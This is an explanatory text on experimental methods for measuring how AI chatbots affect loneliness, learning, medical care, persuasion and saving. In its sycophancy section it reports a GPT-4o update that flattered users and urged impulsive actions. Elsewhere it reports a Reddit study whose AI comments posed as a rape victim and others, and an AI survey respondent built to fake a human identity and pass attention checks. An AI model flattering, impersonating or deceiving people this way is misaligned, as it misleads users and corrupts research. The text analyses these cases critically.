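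Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered another survey, and the two-week group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This difference is larger than the earlier one, but it is weak evidence that the effect grew, because fewer people answered and the researchers used a different statistical model. The two-week group also said they were using AI less. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no clear difference in use, so the lower loneliness may have had another cause, or people may have misjudged how much they used AI.

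The main weakness is differential attrition. The final survey of the two-week period reached 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the one-day group only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who dropped out, but the effect on loneliness is small enough that the missing people could account for it. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Having the control group give up AI for a day reduces this problem but can't remove it.

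Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had stayed off AI as instructed. The main analysis kept participants who used AI anyway in their assigned groups, so it probably underestimates the effect of two full weeks without AI.

### Why adding and removing AI have different effects

Zhao and colleagues' finding that giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations doesn't show that giving people AI would increase loneliness by the same amount. Their deactivation experiment took away AI for work, shopping and information all at once. The trials that added AI gave people a few minutes of extra conversation a day, and most participants could presumably still use other AI. The deactivation experiment's participants were also established users willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out anyone who valued it more than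 that.

The effect of removing an AI product can differ from the effect of adding it, even for the same person. If a savings chatbot gets a woman to set up an automatic transfer, she saves more, and her saving doesn't change when the chatbot is removed a year later. A man who stopped keeping a budget because the chatbot did it for him might save less after losing the chatbot than he did before he had it.

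A company deciding whether to offer a chatbot to new customers needs to know the effect of adding it. The effect of removing a product is more relevant to a regulator considering a ban on one that millions of people already use, although paying people to stop using it for two weeks is only a rough guide to a permanent ban. Zhao and colleagues point out that trials that introduce AI will become harder to run as fewer people remain who have never used it.

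A team can estimate both effects in one trial by adding a withdrawal period.

1. Randomly assign 2,000 people to use the savings chatbot for a month and 1,000 to a control group that never gets it.
2. At the end of the month, randomly choose half of the 2,000 to lose access, including those who have stopped using it.
3. Compare how many people in each of the three groups save during the second month.

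| Group | Saved in the second month |
|---|---|
| Kept the chatbot | 40% |
| Lost the chatbot after a month | 36% |
| Never had it | 30% |

The group that lost the chatbot still saves 6 percentage points more than the control group, which is the lasting effect of a month's use. Keeping the chatbot for another month adds 4 points. If the team had not withdrawn the chatbot at random, it would see only a 10-point effect and could not tell how much of it depends on continued access.

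People who lose one chatbot may simply open another, so the team again needs to ask about other AI use. It should also tell participants at enrollment that access might end after a month. Losing a savings tool is unlikely to upset many people, but losing an AI companion might, so a trial of companions needs a gentler ending and someone distressed participants can contact.

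## Experiments with real users in real settings

Most people in the trials described so far talked with an AI because researchers paid them to. In a field experiment, people come across the AI where they normally would, such as in a banking app or before a medical appointment. Researchers can often measure outcomes using records that the bank or hospital already keeps. Participants may not know about the experiment, in which case they have little reason to try to please the researchers. But the researchers have less control over who uses the AI, how much they use it and what else changes in the meantime.

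### Four ways to randomize

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a savings chatbot in its app makes customers save more. It could run four kinds of experiment.

| Design | What the bank does | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product change | Gives a random half of current users a new version | The effect of replacing the old version | No comparison with having no chatbot |
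| Random access | Opens the chatbot to a random half of customers | The effect of offering the chatbot | Many customers will ignore it |
| Random encouragement | Opens it to everyone and sends a random half a message recommending it | The effect of use on people the message persuades to try it | Strong assumptions and a large sample |
| Staged rollout | Opens it at one branch after another, in random order | The effect of offering it while some branches still wait | The comparison ends when the last branch gets it |

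Companies call a randomized product change an A/B test. A staged rollout suits a company that has already decided to give everyone the product, because it only has to randomize when each group gets it. If a bank instead started with the branches whose managers were most enthusiastic, customers there might save more for reasons unrelated to the product.

The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes research that could not randomize when students started using AI. It compared the change in students' scores after they started with the change among students who had not started yet. Scores on monthly closed-book exams dropped by 20% within six months. This is an effect of AI only if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way, which might not hold if some students turned to AI because they were falling behind. The full drop in entrance exam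 scores took about two years to appear, so even a randomized rollout would miss such an effect if every school got the AI within a few months.

### From encouragement to the effect of use

Encouraging random people to use an AI is useful when researchers can't withhold it, as with ChatGPT. For example, a bank could send a message recommending its chatbot to 10,000 random customers and nothing to another 10,000.

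| | Message | No message |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot | 35% | 15% |
| Saved that month | 32% | 30% |

The message raised use by 20 percentage points and saving by 2. About 15% of customers would have used the chatbot anyway and 65% did not use it even with the message, so the message should have made no difference to their saving. The whole 2 points must then come from the remaining 20%, and the effect of the chatbot on them is

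2 / 0.20 = 10 percentage points.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The bank chose who got the message at random.
- The message clearly raised use.
- The message affected saving only by getting people to use the chatbot.
- The message did not put off anyone who would otherwise have used the chatbot.
- One customer's message did not affect another customer's saving.

The third assumption is the most likely to fail. A message that begins "Thinking about saving?" may prompt some people to save without opening the chatbot. If the message alone accounted for 1 point of the 2-point increase in saving, the chatbot's effect on the people who tried it would be 5 points instead of 10. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such error by five. The bank can reduce the problem by sending the other customers a message about saving that doesn't mention the chatbot.

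Dividing by 0.20 also makes the 95% interval five times as wide. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval for the 2-point difference runs from about 0.7 to 3.3, so the interval for the effect of use runs from about 4 to 16 points. With 1,000 in each group, it would run from roughly −10 to 30. Even a precise estimate applies only to people whom the message persuades to try the chatbot. They may differ from people who would use it without the message and from people who would never use it.

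### Chatbot advice before a doctor's visit

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the hospital's 179 participating physicians to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. When a patient booked online with an exposed physician, a computer randomized, with equal probability, whether the patient got a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging its use. Patients of unexposed physicians never got the link. The physicians did not know about the experiment.

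The researchers took outcomes from the hospital's medical records, which listed each visit's diagnoses, prescriptions, test orders and prices. They could therefore study 11,666 completed visits to exposed physicians without questioning patients. Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link, so the researchers report both the effect of offering the link (an intention-to-treat estimate) and the implied effect of using the chatbot.

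| Share of visits with | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot (95% interval) | Implied effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prescription | 87% | −4.6 points (−5.8 to −3.4) | −27 points |
| A diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points (1.1 to 4.3) | +16 points |

Both changes match the advice in the chat logs. When the chatbot brought up diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Chen, Li and colleagues think developers train models to recommend drugs cautiously partly to avoid legal liability. Six other widely used models gave similarly lopsided advice when the researchers sent them the same opening messages.

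The evidence that offering the chatbot reduced prescriptions is convincing, but the 27-point estimate for the effect of using it is less certain. That estimate implies that more than one in four users went without a prescription they would otherwise have received, even though users sent only about 1.2 messages per visit on average. It also assumes that the link and the accompanying message had no effect on patients who didn't use the chatbot. If the chatbot's landing page or the hospital's message made some of those patients more cautious about medicines, the estimate is too high.

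The researchers used the unexposed physicians to check for spillover, which occurs when the treatment affects people outside the treatment group. If physicians who kept hearing doubts about antibiotics had prescribed fewer to everyone, prescribing would have fallen in the control group too, and the chatbot's effect would have looked smaller. But patients without the link got much the same care from exposed and unexposed physicians, and the two groups of physicians did not differ after the experiment ended. This finding may not hold where most patients use AI, because only about one in twelve of the exposed physicians' online bookings involved a patient who had used the chatbot.

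To see which effects lasted, the researchers looked up the same patients' visits from October to December 2025, three to six months later. They grouped patients by whether they had the link at their first visit during the experiment, so the later results are best compared with the effects at those first visits.

| Effect of having had the link | First visit during the experiment | Visits three to six months later |
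|---|---|---|
| On prescriptions | −3.7 points (−5.3 to −2.1) | −0.3 points (−1.9 to 1.3) |
| On diagnostic tests | +3.6 points (1.8 to 5.4) | +1.6 points (−0.2 to 3.4) |

The effect on prescriptions had mostly or entirely faded. The effect on tests may have persisted, but the interval includes zero, and Chen, Li and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They propose that patients may have kept asking for tests or consulting other AI tools. A test in June could also have led to a repeat test in November without changing what the patient wanted.

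The experiment also shows why records are worth collecting. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with the link said they would fully follow their physician's advice, compared with about 90% of the others. But according to the records, patients with the link were about as likely as the others to buy the medicines and complete the tests their physician had ordered. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with the link answered less often, so the lower figure may be partly due to who replied.

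### Taking AI help away from students

A school can directly measure how students perform without AI by giving an exam. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, studied nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in which the teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practiced, and then everyone took an exam with no books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The school had already placed students in classes at random, so assigning whole classes to each condition still gave comparable groups.

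| Average score, out of 100 | Practice, with AI if assigned | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practiced with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, a difference of 5.4 points with a 95% interval from about 1 to 10. GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores. A study that measured only practice scores would have concluded that both tools helped. A survey of the students would also have missed the harm, because those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

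The exam came in the same session as the practice, so it measured performance immediately after the AI was removed. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested students after a week, in an experiment with more than 6,000 Tennessee middle-school students on the same mathematics platform. A computer decided at login whether each student got an AI tutor designed not to give away answers, and whether the student had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. Among students who had to meet this requirement, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the first type of exercise they had practiced. That gain was only marginally significant, and the tutor made essentially no difference on the same type of exercise from a topic they had not practiced.

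The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the harm in Turkey came from a chatbot that would hand over the answer. A 12-week study of chess training also suggests that the form of help matters. All 216 participants had some AI help (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). Those who could ask for it whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who got it only at set moments improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* These figures include no group that trained without AI, so they can't show whether either kind of help was worse than none. AI access doesn't always hurt later performance. In a randomized experiment in higher education, Reyes found that students with AI access learned more and still had the gains a week later. The essays they wrote then, without AI, also improved in style and relevance.

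### How many people would talk with the AI?

An effect among people who are paid or told to talk with an AI is weak evidence of how many would do so otherwise. Even in school, access may not lead to much use. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly assigned students practiced on Khan Academy with its AI tutor. Of these students, 96% tried the tutor, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days. Being assigned to the program raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy does without AI.

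Political campaigns have a harder time because people can ignore them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. To study acceptance, they ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 people. In one, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the other, which covered three issues, the chatbot did no better than real 30- to 60-second campaign ads.

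They then tried to find people who would talk with the chatbot outside a survey. If each conversation had the same lasting 5-point effect, winning over one person would take 20 conversations.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram-style ads from Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 |
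| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the cost of persuading someone with video ads at $100, so the chatbot appears much cheaper, but few people could be recruited to talk with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had an effect of 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the ad was about 0.04 points. The researchers estimate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would win 57,000 votes, and that Prolific's whole US membership would yield only 5,500.

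The cost comparison also depends heavily on how much of a video ad's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The researchers asked 12 experts, whose median estimate was 14%, but used the lowest estimate, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its full effect. At 14%, a video ad would have an effect of 0.7 percentage points per view. Each view costs about 5 cents, so persuading one person would cost 0.05 / 0.007, or about $7. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade voters.

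Getting attention is much harder for a campaign that has to draw people to its own chatbot than for a company whose chatbot hundreds of millions of people already consult. To estimate the total influence of a widely used chatbot, researchers need to know how often its users raise a subject and how much each conversation changes them.

### When a company measures only approval

Even a perfectly randomized experiment can lead a company to the wrong decision if it measures the wrong outcome. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

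Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and an A/B test, in which the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

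The A/B test may well have correctly identified which version users preferred. People often like flattery, so their approval was a poor guide to whether the new version was good for them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. A model trained partly to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, regardless of its other effects on people.

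The short duration made matters worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A one-day test also would not have shown how quickly people tired of the warm chatbots in the four-week trial.

A better A/B test would keep a random group of users on the old version for several months and ask a sample from both groups about their lives. For example, researchers could follow up with people who had asked for advice about a quarrel and ask two weeks later whether they had made up. OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testing. It did not report whether the withdrawn update changed what anyone did, so the episode is good evidence that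 the test was too narrow, but not that the update had lasting effects.

### Spillover, updates and access to data

People in a field experiment talk with one another, so a treatment can also affect the control group. Suppose the savings chatbot raises the share of customers who save from 30% to 40%, but half of the control group hears tips from friends who have it. If those tips raise saving in that half by 4 points, the control group's figure rises to 32%, and the measured effect falls from 10 points to 8. Similarly, in the Tennessee experiment with the new tutor, classmates could have different versions, so a student without AI might have read hints on a neighbor's screen. The bank can limit this problem by randomizing whole households or branches, as Bastani and colleagues did with classes, but the estimate becomes less precise because people in the same branch tend to resemble each other.

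To measure the spillover, researchers can randomize at two levels, as at the Chinese hospital. The bank could randomly choose some branches where a random half of the customers get the chatbot and others where nobody does. Any difference between customers without the chatbot at the two kinds of branches would then be due only to their neighbors' access.

The AI may also change during the study. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, so a year-long trial of "ChatGPT" would have tested several versions. Researchers who run their own chatbot can fix the model version, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues did in each of their survey experiments. Those who study a commercial product usually can't, so they should enroll all groups over the same period, record which version each person used and when, and check whether the effect changed after an update. Otherwise,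 they could mistake a change caused by an update for an effect that builds up or fades with use.

Outside researchers often depend on a company for this information and for records of who was assigned to which version. The company may refuse, or share only favorable results. Working with an institution that holds the outcome data partly solves this problem. The hospital provided medical records, which the researchers linked to the chatbot's logs through patient identifiers. A team working with a bank should agree in advance on access to the assignments, usage logs, version dates and savings data, and on its right to publish whatever it finds. Without a partner, a team can recruit users willing to share their own records, but those users may not be typical.

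### Consent and the Reddit experiment

People who use an app expect it to change, and few of them read a consent form before an A/B test. Testing without explicit consent is easiest to defend when the company could reasonably release either version and nobody faces more risk than they would in an ordinary update. It is much harder to defend when researchers deliberately make a version worse or put an AI where people don't expect one.

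In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had experimented on its members without telling them. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over several months, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used a separate AI to guess users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their past posts, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

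*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports how the researchers defended their study. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, that users had asked for opposing arguments, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. They had also checked every comment for harmful content. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and it declined to block publication.

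The moderators objected that the researchers had never asked them and had manipulated people instead of just observing them. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared that members would stop trusting that they were talking with people, which could keep the forum from serving its purpose.

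The researchers were right that labeling each comment as AI would have changed what they were measuring, but they could still have approached the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who ask first. They could also have tested AI's arguments without false claims of having been raped. Those claims make the results harder to interpret, because a reader may have changed her mind out of respect for the invented experience. Members learned of the experiment only afterwards, when it was too late to refuse.

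A draft of the study reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. The study measured persuasiveness by how often users awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a comment that changed their view. A delta is a public action by a real user, but it doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a month later or behaved differently because of it.

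A team could study the same question with consent by asking forum members to join a study in which some replies over the next three months might come from an AI. The team would randomly choose which posts get an AI reply and would not tell members which replies those were. Volunteers might read more suspiciously than other members, so the effect could be smaller than in the secret version. But they would also have agreed to answer questions months later, which a study of lasting influence needs.

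## Fixing the sample size and the analysis in advance

An effect that fades to 40% of its original size takes about six times as many people to detect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A team that bases its sample size on the effect it expects on the first day will therefore usually have too few people to detect the effect that remains at follow-up.

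### How many people a fading effect needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone saved, a common formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of savers the team expects in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the chatbot has no effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power.

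Suppose half of the control group would save and the chatbot initially raises this share to 60%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.10², or about 384, which can be rounded up to 390. If the effect fades about as fast as in the political persuasion experiments, roughly 4 of the 10 points will be left after a month and 1.5 after ten months.

| Time of measurement | Effect | People needed per group | Recruits per group if a third drop out |
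|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the chat | 10 points | 390 | 390 (no follow-up) |
| One month | 4 points | 2,450 | 3,700 |
| Ten months | 1.5 points | 17,400 | 26,100 |

Losing a third of participants is realistic. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) lost 32.7% of its 254 participants within seven days.

A study needs the most people to detect a given difference in percentage points when the base rate is near 50%. Rare harms are still hard to study because the differences are so small. If a chatbot raised the share of people who default on a loan from 1% to 1.5%, a relative increase of 50%, a study would need about 7,700 people per group to detect it.

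Many teams have a fixed budget, so they should start with the sample size they can afford and calculate the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest true effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting, and it equals about 2.8 standard errors. With 800 people per group at follow-up and a base rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the minimum detectable effect is 7 points. Such a study would have only a 36% chance of detecting a 4-point effect. If it did detect the effect, it would overestimate it, because only estimates above 4.9 points would be statistically significant.

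### What a baseline measure saves

Adjusting for each person's earlier saving makes the estimate more precise, as adjusting for a rating before the chat does. Either adjustment reduces the required sample to about 1 − *r*² times its original size, where *r* is the correlation between the baseline measure and the outcome.

| Correlation with the outcome | People per group for 4 points | People per group for 1.5 points |
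|---|---|---|
| No baseline measure | 2,450 | 17,400 |
| 0.5 | 1,840 | 13,050 |
| 0.7 | 1,250 | 8,870 |
| 0.8 | 880 | 6,260 |

The correlation between people's first and last scores usually weakens as the follow-up gets later, so a team should not use the correlation from a one-week pilot to plan a ten-month study. It should also adjust for first scores by regression instead of subtracting them from the last scores. Subtraction multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation, so it leaves the sample unchanged when *r* is 0.5 and increases it when *r* is lower.

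For an outcome on a scale, a study without a baseline measure needs 2 × 7.84 / *d*² people per group. Menzel and colleagues wanted to detect a *d* of 0.30, which by this formula takes about 350 people in all. They planned to recruit 220, including an allowance for dropout, so they presumably counted on their baseline measure to make up the difference.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of safety

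Suppose the savings company worries that its chatbot makes people overconfident and leads some to take out high-interest loans. It decides in advance that an increase of 2 percentage points or more in the share who do so would be unacceptable. Here are three results it might get.

| People per group | Took a loan: control | Took a loan: chatbot | Difference (90% interval) | Statistically significant? | Increase of 2 points ruled out? |
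|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.0% | 6.5% | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) | No | No |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 5.2% | +0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 5.0% | 5.8% | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | Yes | Yes |

The company could truthfully report "no significant increase in borrowing" in either of the first two cases, but only the second is reassuring. The smallest study does not rule out four more borrowers in every hundred users. In the largest study, the usual test shows that the chatbot increases borrowing, and the equivalence test shows that the increase is smaller than the company had said it would tolerate.

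The result passes an equivalence test with this margin if the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 points. Researchers conventionally use a 90% interval because the procedure combines two tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate. If only harm matters, the team can use a non-inferiority test, which ignores the lower end, because it would not be a concern if the chatbot reduced borrowing by 3 points.

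If the chatbot has no effect on borrowing, a study with about 1,470 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point increase. If the chatbot raises borrowing by 1 point, the study needs about 6,400 people per group for the same chance, because the true effect is much closer to the 2-point margin.

The team has to base the margin on the consequences of an effect that size, not on the study's budget. Among a million users, 2 percentage points means 20,000 additional borrowers, and a company that chooses this margin should be ready to defend that number. The team also has to choose the margin before seeing the interval, because choosing it afterward can make almost any result look safe.

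### What to write down before the study

A preregistration prevents this by publicly recording the margin, and every other choice that could change the result, before the data exist. A preregistration for an AI study needs some entries that one for a trial of a leaflet would not.

| What to fix | Example for the savings study |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome and date | Any deposit of £10 or more, according to bank records, in the sixth month after the first chat |
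| Main comparison | Chatbot against no contact, everyone in their assigned group, adjusted for deposits in the month before |
| AI system | Dated model version, full prompts, settings, memory and tools |
| Exclusions | People who fail an identity or automation check before assignment, and nobody afterwards |
| Automated grader | Model version, prompt and cut-off, plus 500 conversations that two people code without knowing the group |
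| Multiple tests | One primary outcome; four secondary outcomes share a corrected threshold |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 3,700 people per group or on June 30, with no earlier look at the results |
| Change of model | Pause enrollment in all groups at once and report results separately for each version |

Readers can learn little from a product's name about what participants talked with. Menzel and colleagues report the dated version of Claude Sonnet that their breakup chatbot used, but the model was only part of the system. At each turn, one call to the model wrote the reply, following instructions that changed over four phases of the conversation. A second call checked whether the user had reached five milestones, such as voicing a belief that was holding them back. Repeating the study with the same model and a single prompt would test a different treatment.

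Providers also release new models faster than researchers can finish a study. Xu and Malkin (2026) note in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that every major provider released new models between their data collection and the end of their analysis. Researchers should therefore also state in the plan whether a follow-up will go ahead if the provider has retired the model. A follow-up to a single-session study can go ahead, since participants only have to answer questions, but a trial of continued use may have to end.

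Researchers often use a language model to label conversations, for example to count how often the chatbot flattered someone. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how often such labels lead to wrong statistical conclusions, using 18 models, 37 labeling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue, with some models. Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so careful wording offers little protection. A team that can choose the labeling model after seeing the results can also pick the one that gives the answer it wants. The plan should therefore name the model and include a sample of conversations that people label.

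Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a chatbot has no effect on anything and a team tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Šidák correction, which Xu and Malkin used, lowers the threshold for each of *k* tests to 1 − 0.95^(1/*k*), or about 0.005 for ten. Keeping 80% power at that threshold requires about 70% more participants than testing one outcome at the 5% level, which is a good reason to have a single primary outcome.

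This kind of correction suits a claim that the chatbot changed at least one outcome. Using it to dismiss signs of harm would be a mistake, because a stricter threshold makes every harm harder to detect. If a company wants to claim that its chatbot is safe on all ten outcomes, each outcome should pass its own equivalence test. No correction is needed in that case, because the company can't make the claim if even one test fails.

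Looking at the results early causes a similar problem. If there is no real effect, a team that checks five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as it sees *p* < 0.05, still has about a 14% chance of finding one. It can still plan five looks if it fixes a stricter threshold of about 0.016 for each.

### A planned result and an unplanned one

The breakup trial shows how far an unplanned result can be relied on. Menzel and colleagues randomly assigned adults who had been through a breakup either to a 20-minute conversation with *overit*, a chatbot app that questions painful beliefs about the relationship, or to surveys alone. They had preregistered one main outcome, distress after seven days, measured on a scale from 16 to 64. Distress fell by 5.36 points more in the chatbot group than in the survey-only group (95% interval 3.03 to 7.69).

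Menzel and colleagues later decided to contact people again after about a month. The chatbot group was still ahead, by 2.92 points (0.53 to 5.31, *p* = 0.017). The researchers label this follow-up exploratory but put "sustained distress reduction" in the title.

The second result is weaker partly because it is smaller and partly because nobody had committed to an analysis in advance. The 2.92 points come from a statistical model that uses every available answer from all three surveys. A plain comparison of how much the 173 people who replied after a month had improved, using the averages and spreads in the paper, gives 2.58 points with an interval from about −0.4 to 5.5. Both analyses are reasonable, but only the first gives a significant result. The choice hardly matters for the seven-day result, because the plain comparison gives 5.55 points with an interval well above zero. If the month-later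 survey had shown nothing, readers would have had no registered commitment to hold the researchers to.

The gap narrowed between the two follow-ups because people in the control group recovered on their own. The relief in the chatbot group didn't wear off, since distress there kept falling slightly. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

The trial's most striking exploratory finding is that men seemed to benefit far more than women (*p* = 0.003), but that comparison includes only 21 men who used the chatbot. Menzel and colleagues report testing at least nine characteristics that might have changed the effect, and they found no evidence that the registered ones did.

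These findings are useful as hypotheses for another trial. If the true effect after a month is a *d* of 0.26, as it was among those who replied, a trial that measures its primary outcome at one month would need about 230 people per group to return. The breakup trial had 82 in one group and 91 in the other.

### Does preregistration work?

Preregistration works much less well than its reputation suggests, unless the plan is detailed. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in leading economics journals and checked them for signs of p-hacking. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is significant, which leaves a surplus of results just past the 5% threshold.

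Preregistered trials had about the same surplus of barely significant results as other trials. Among preregistered trials, though, results near the significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a full analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimate that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when the trial had a full plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it had only a registration.

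The researchers chose whether to write a plan, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who writes one. Brodeur and colleagues also used a generous definition of preregistration, counting any trial registered before it ended.

The evidence from psychology is less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. They found no sign of less p-hacking in the preregistered studies, though these were much larger, averaging about 960 participants instead of 537. When they checked 300 papers against the papers' preregistrations, they often found that the measures, data collection or statistical model had changed.

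Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis. In 93 of them (69%), the registration contained a different hypothesis or none.

A registration can only restrain researchers if it is specific and somebody compares it with the paper. "We will measure financial well-being after the intervention" would let the savings team choose among dozens of outcomes and dates. A plan is generally specific enough if a stranger could write the analysis code from it. Many teams write the code themselves and run it on invented data before the study starts. Plans will still need changes, but a paper loses little credibility if it lists each change and reports the result under the original plan.

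### Registered reports and unpublished company studies

*Practical routes to preregistration* describes the two stages of a registered report. In the first, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow their plan. Later changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval, but the researchers can add exploratory analyses in the second stage. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

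*An Excess of Positive Results* found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of a sample of standard psychology papers, but in only 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Selective publication is a particular problem for research on AI because companies run many of the experiments and have no general duty to publish them. OpenAI's favorable A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update became public only because the company had to explain why it was withdrawing the update. Suppose a company runs ten studies of a chatbot that increases risky borrowing, and each study has a 36% chance of detecting the increase. On average, six or seven will find no significant effect. If the company publishes only those, the published evidence will be misleading even though each study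 is reported accurately.

Registering every study before it starts would at least let outsiders count the ones that go unpublished. A company worried about revealing an unreleased product could deposit a dated plan that stays sealed until release. A registered report is a stronger safeguard, because the journal accepts the paper before the company knows the results. But journal review takes months, so registered reports suit studies of lasting effects better than tests run in the weeks before a launch.

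### Fake participants and answers written by AI

All these calculations assume the participants are people who do the study themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that kept up an invented identity, made plausible typos and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could also work out the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

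In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to samples from seven platforms. They counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests as possible AI. This included 2.4% of the in-person group, 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance.

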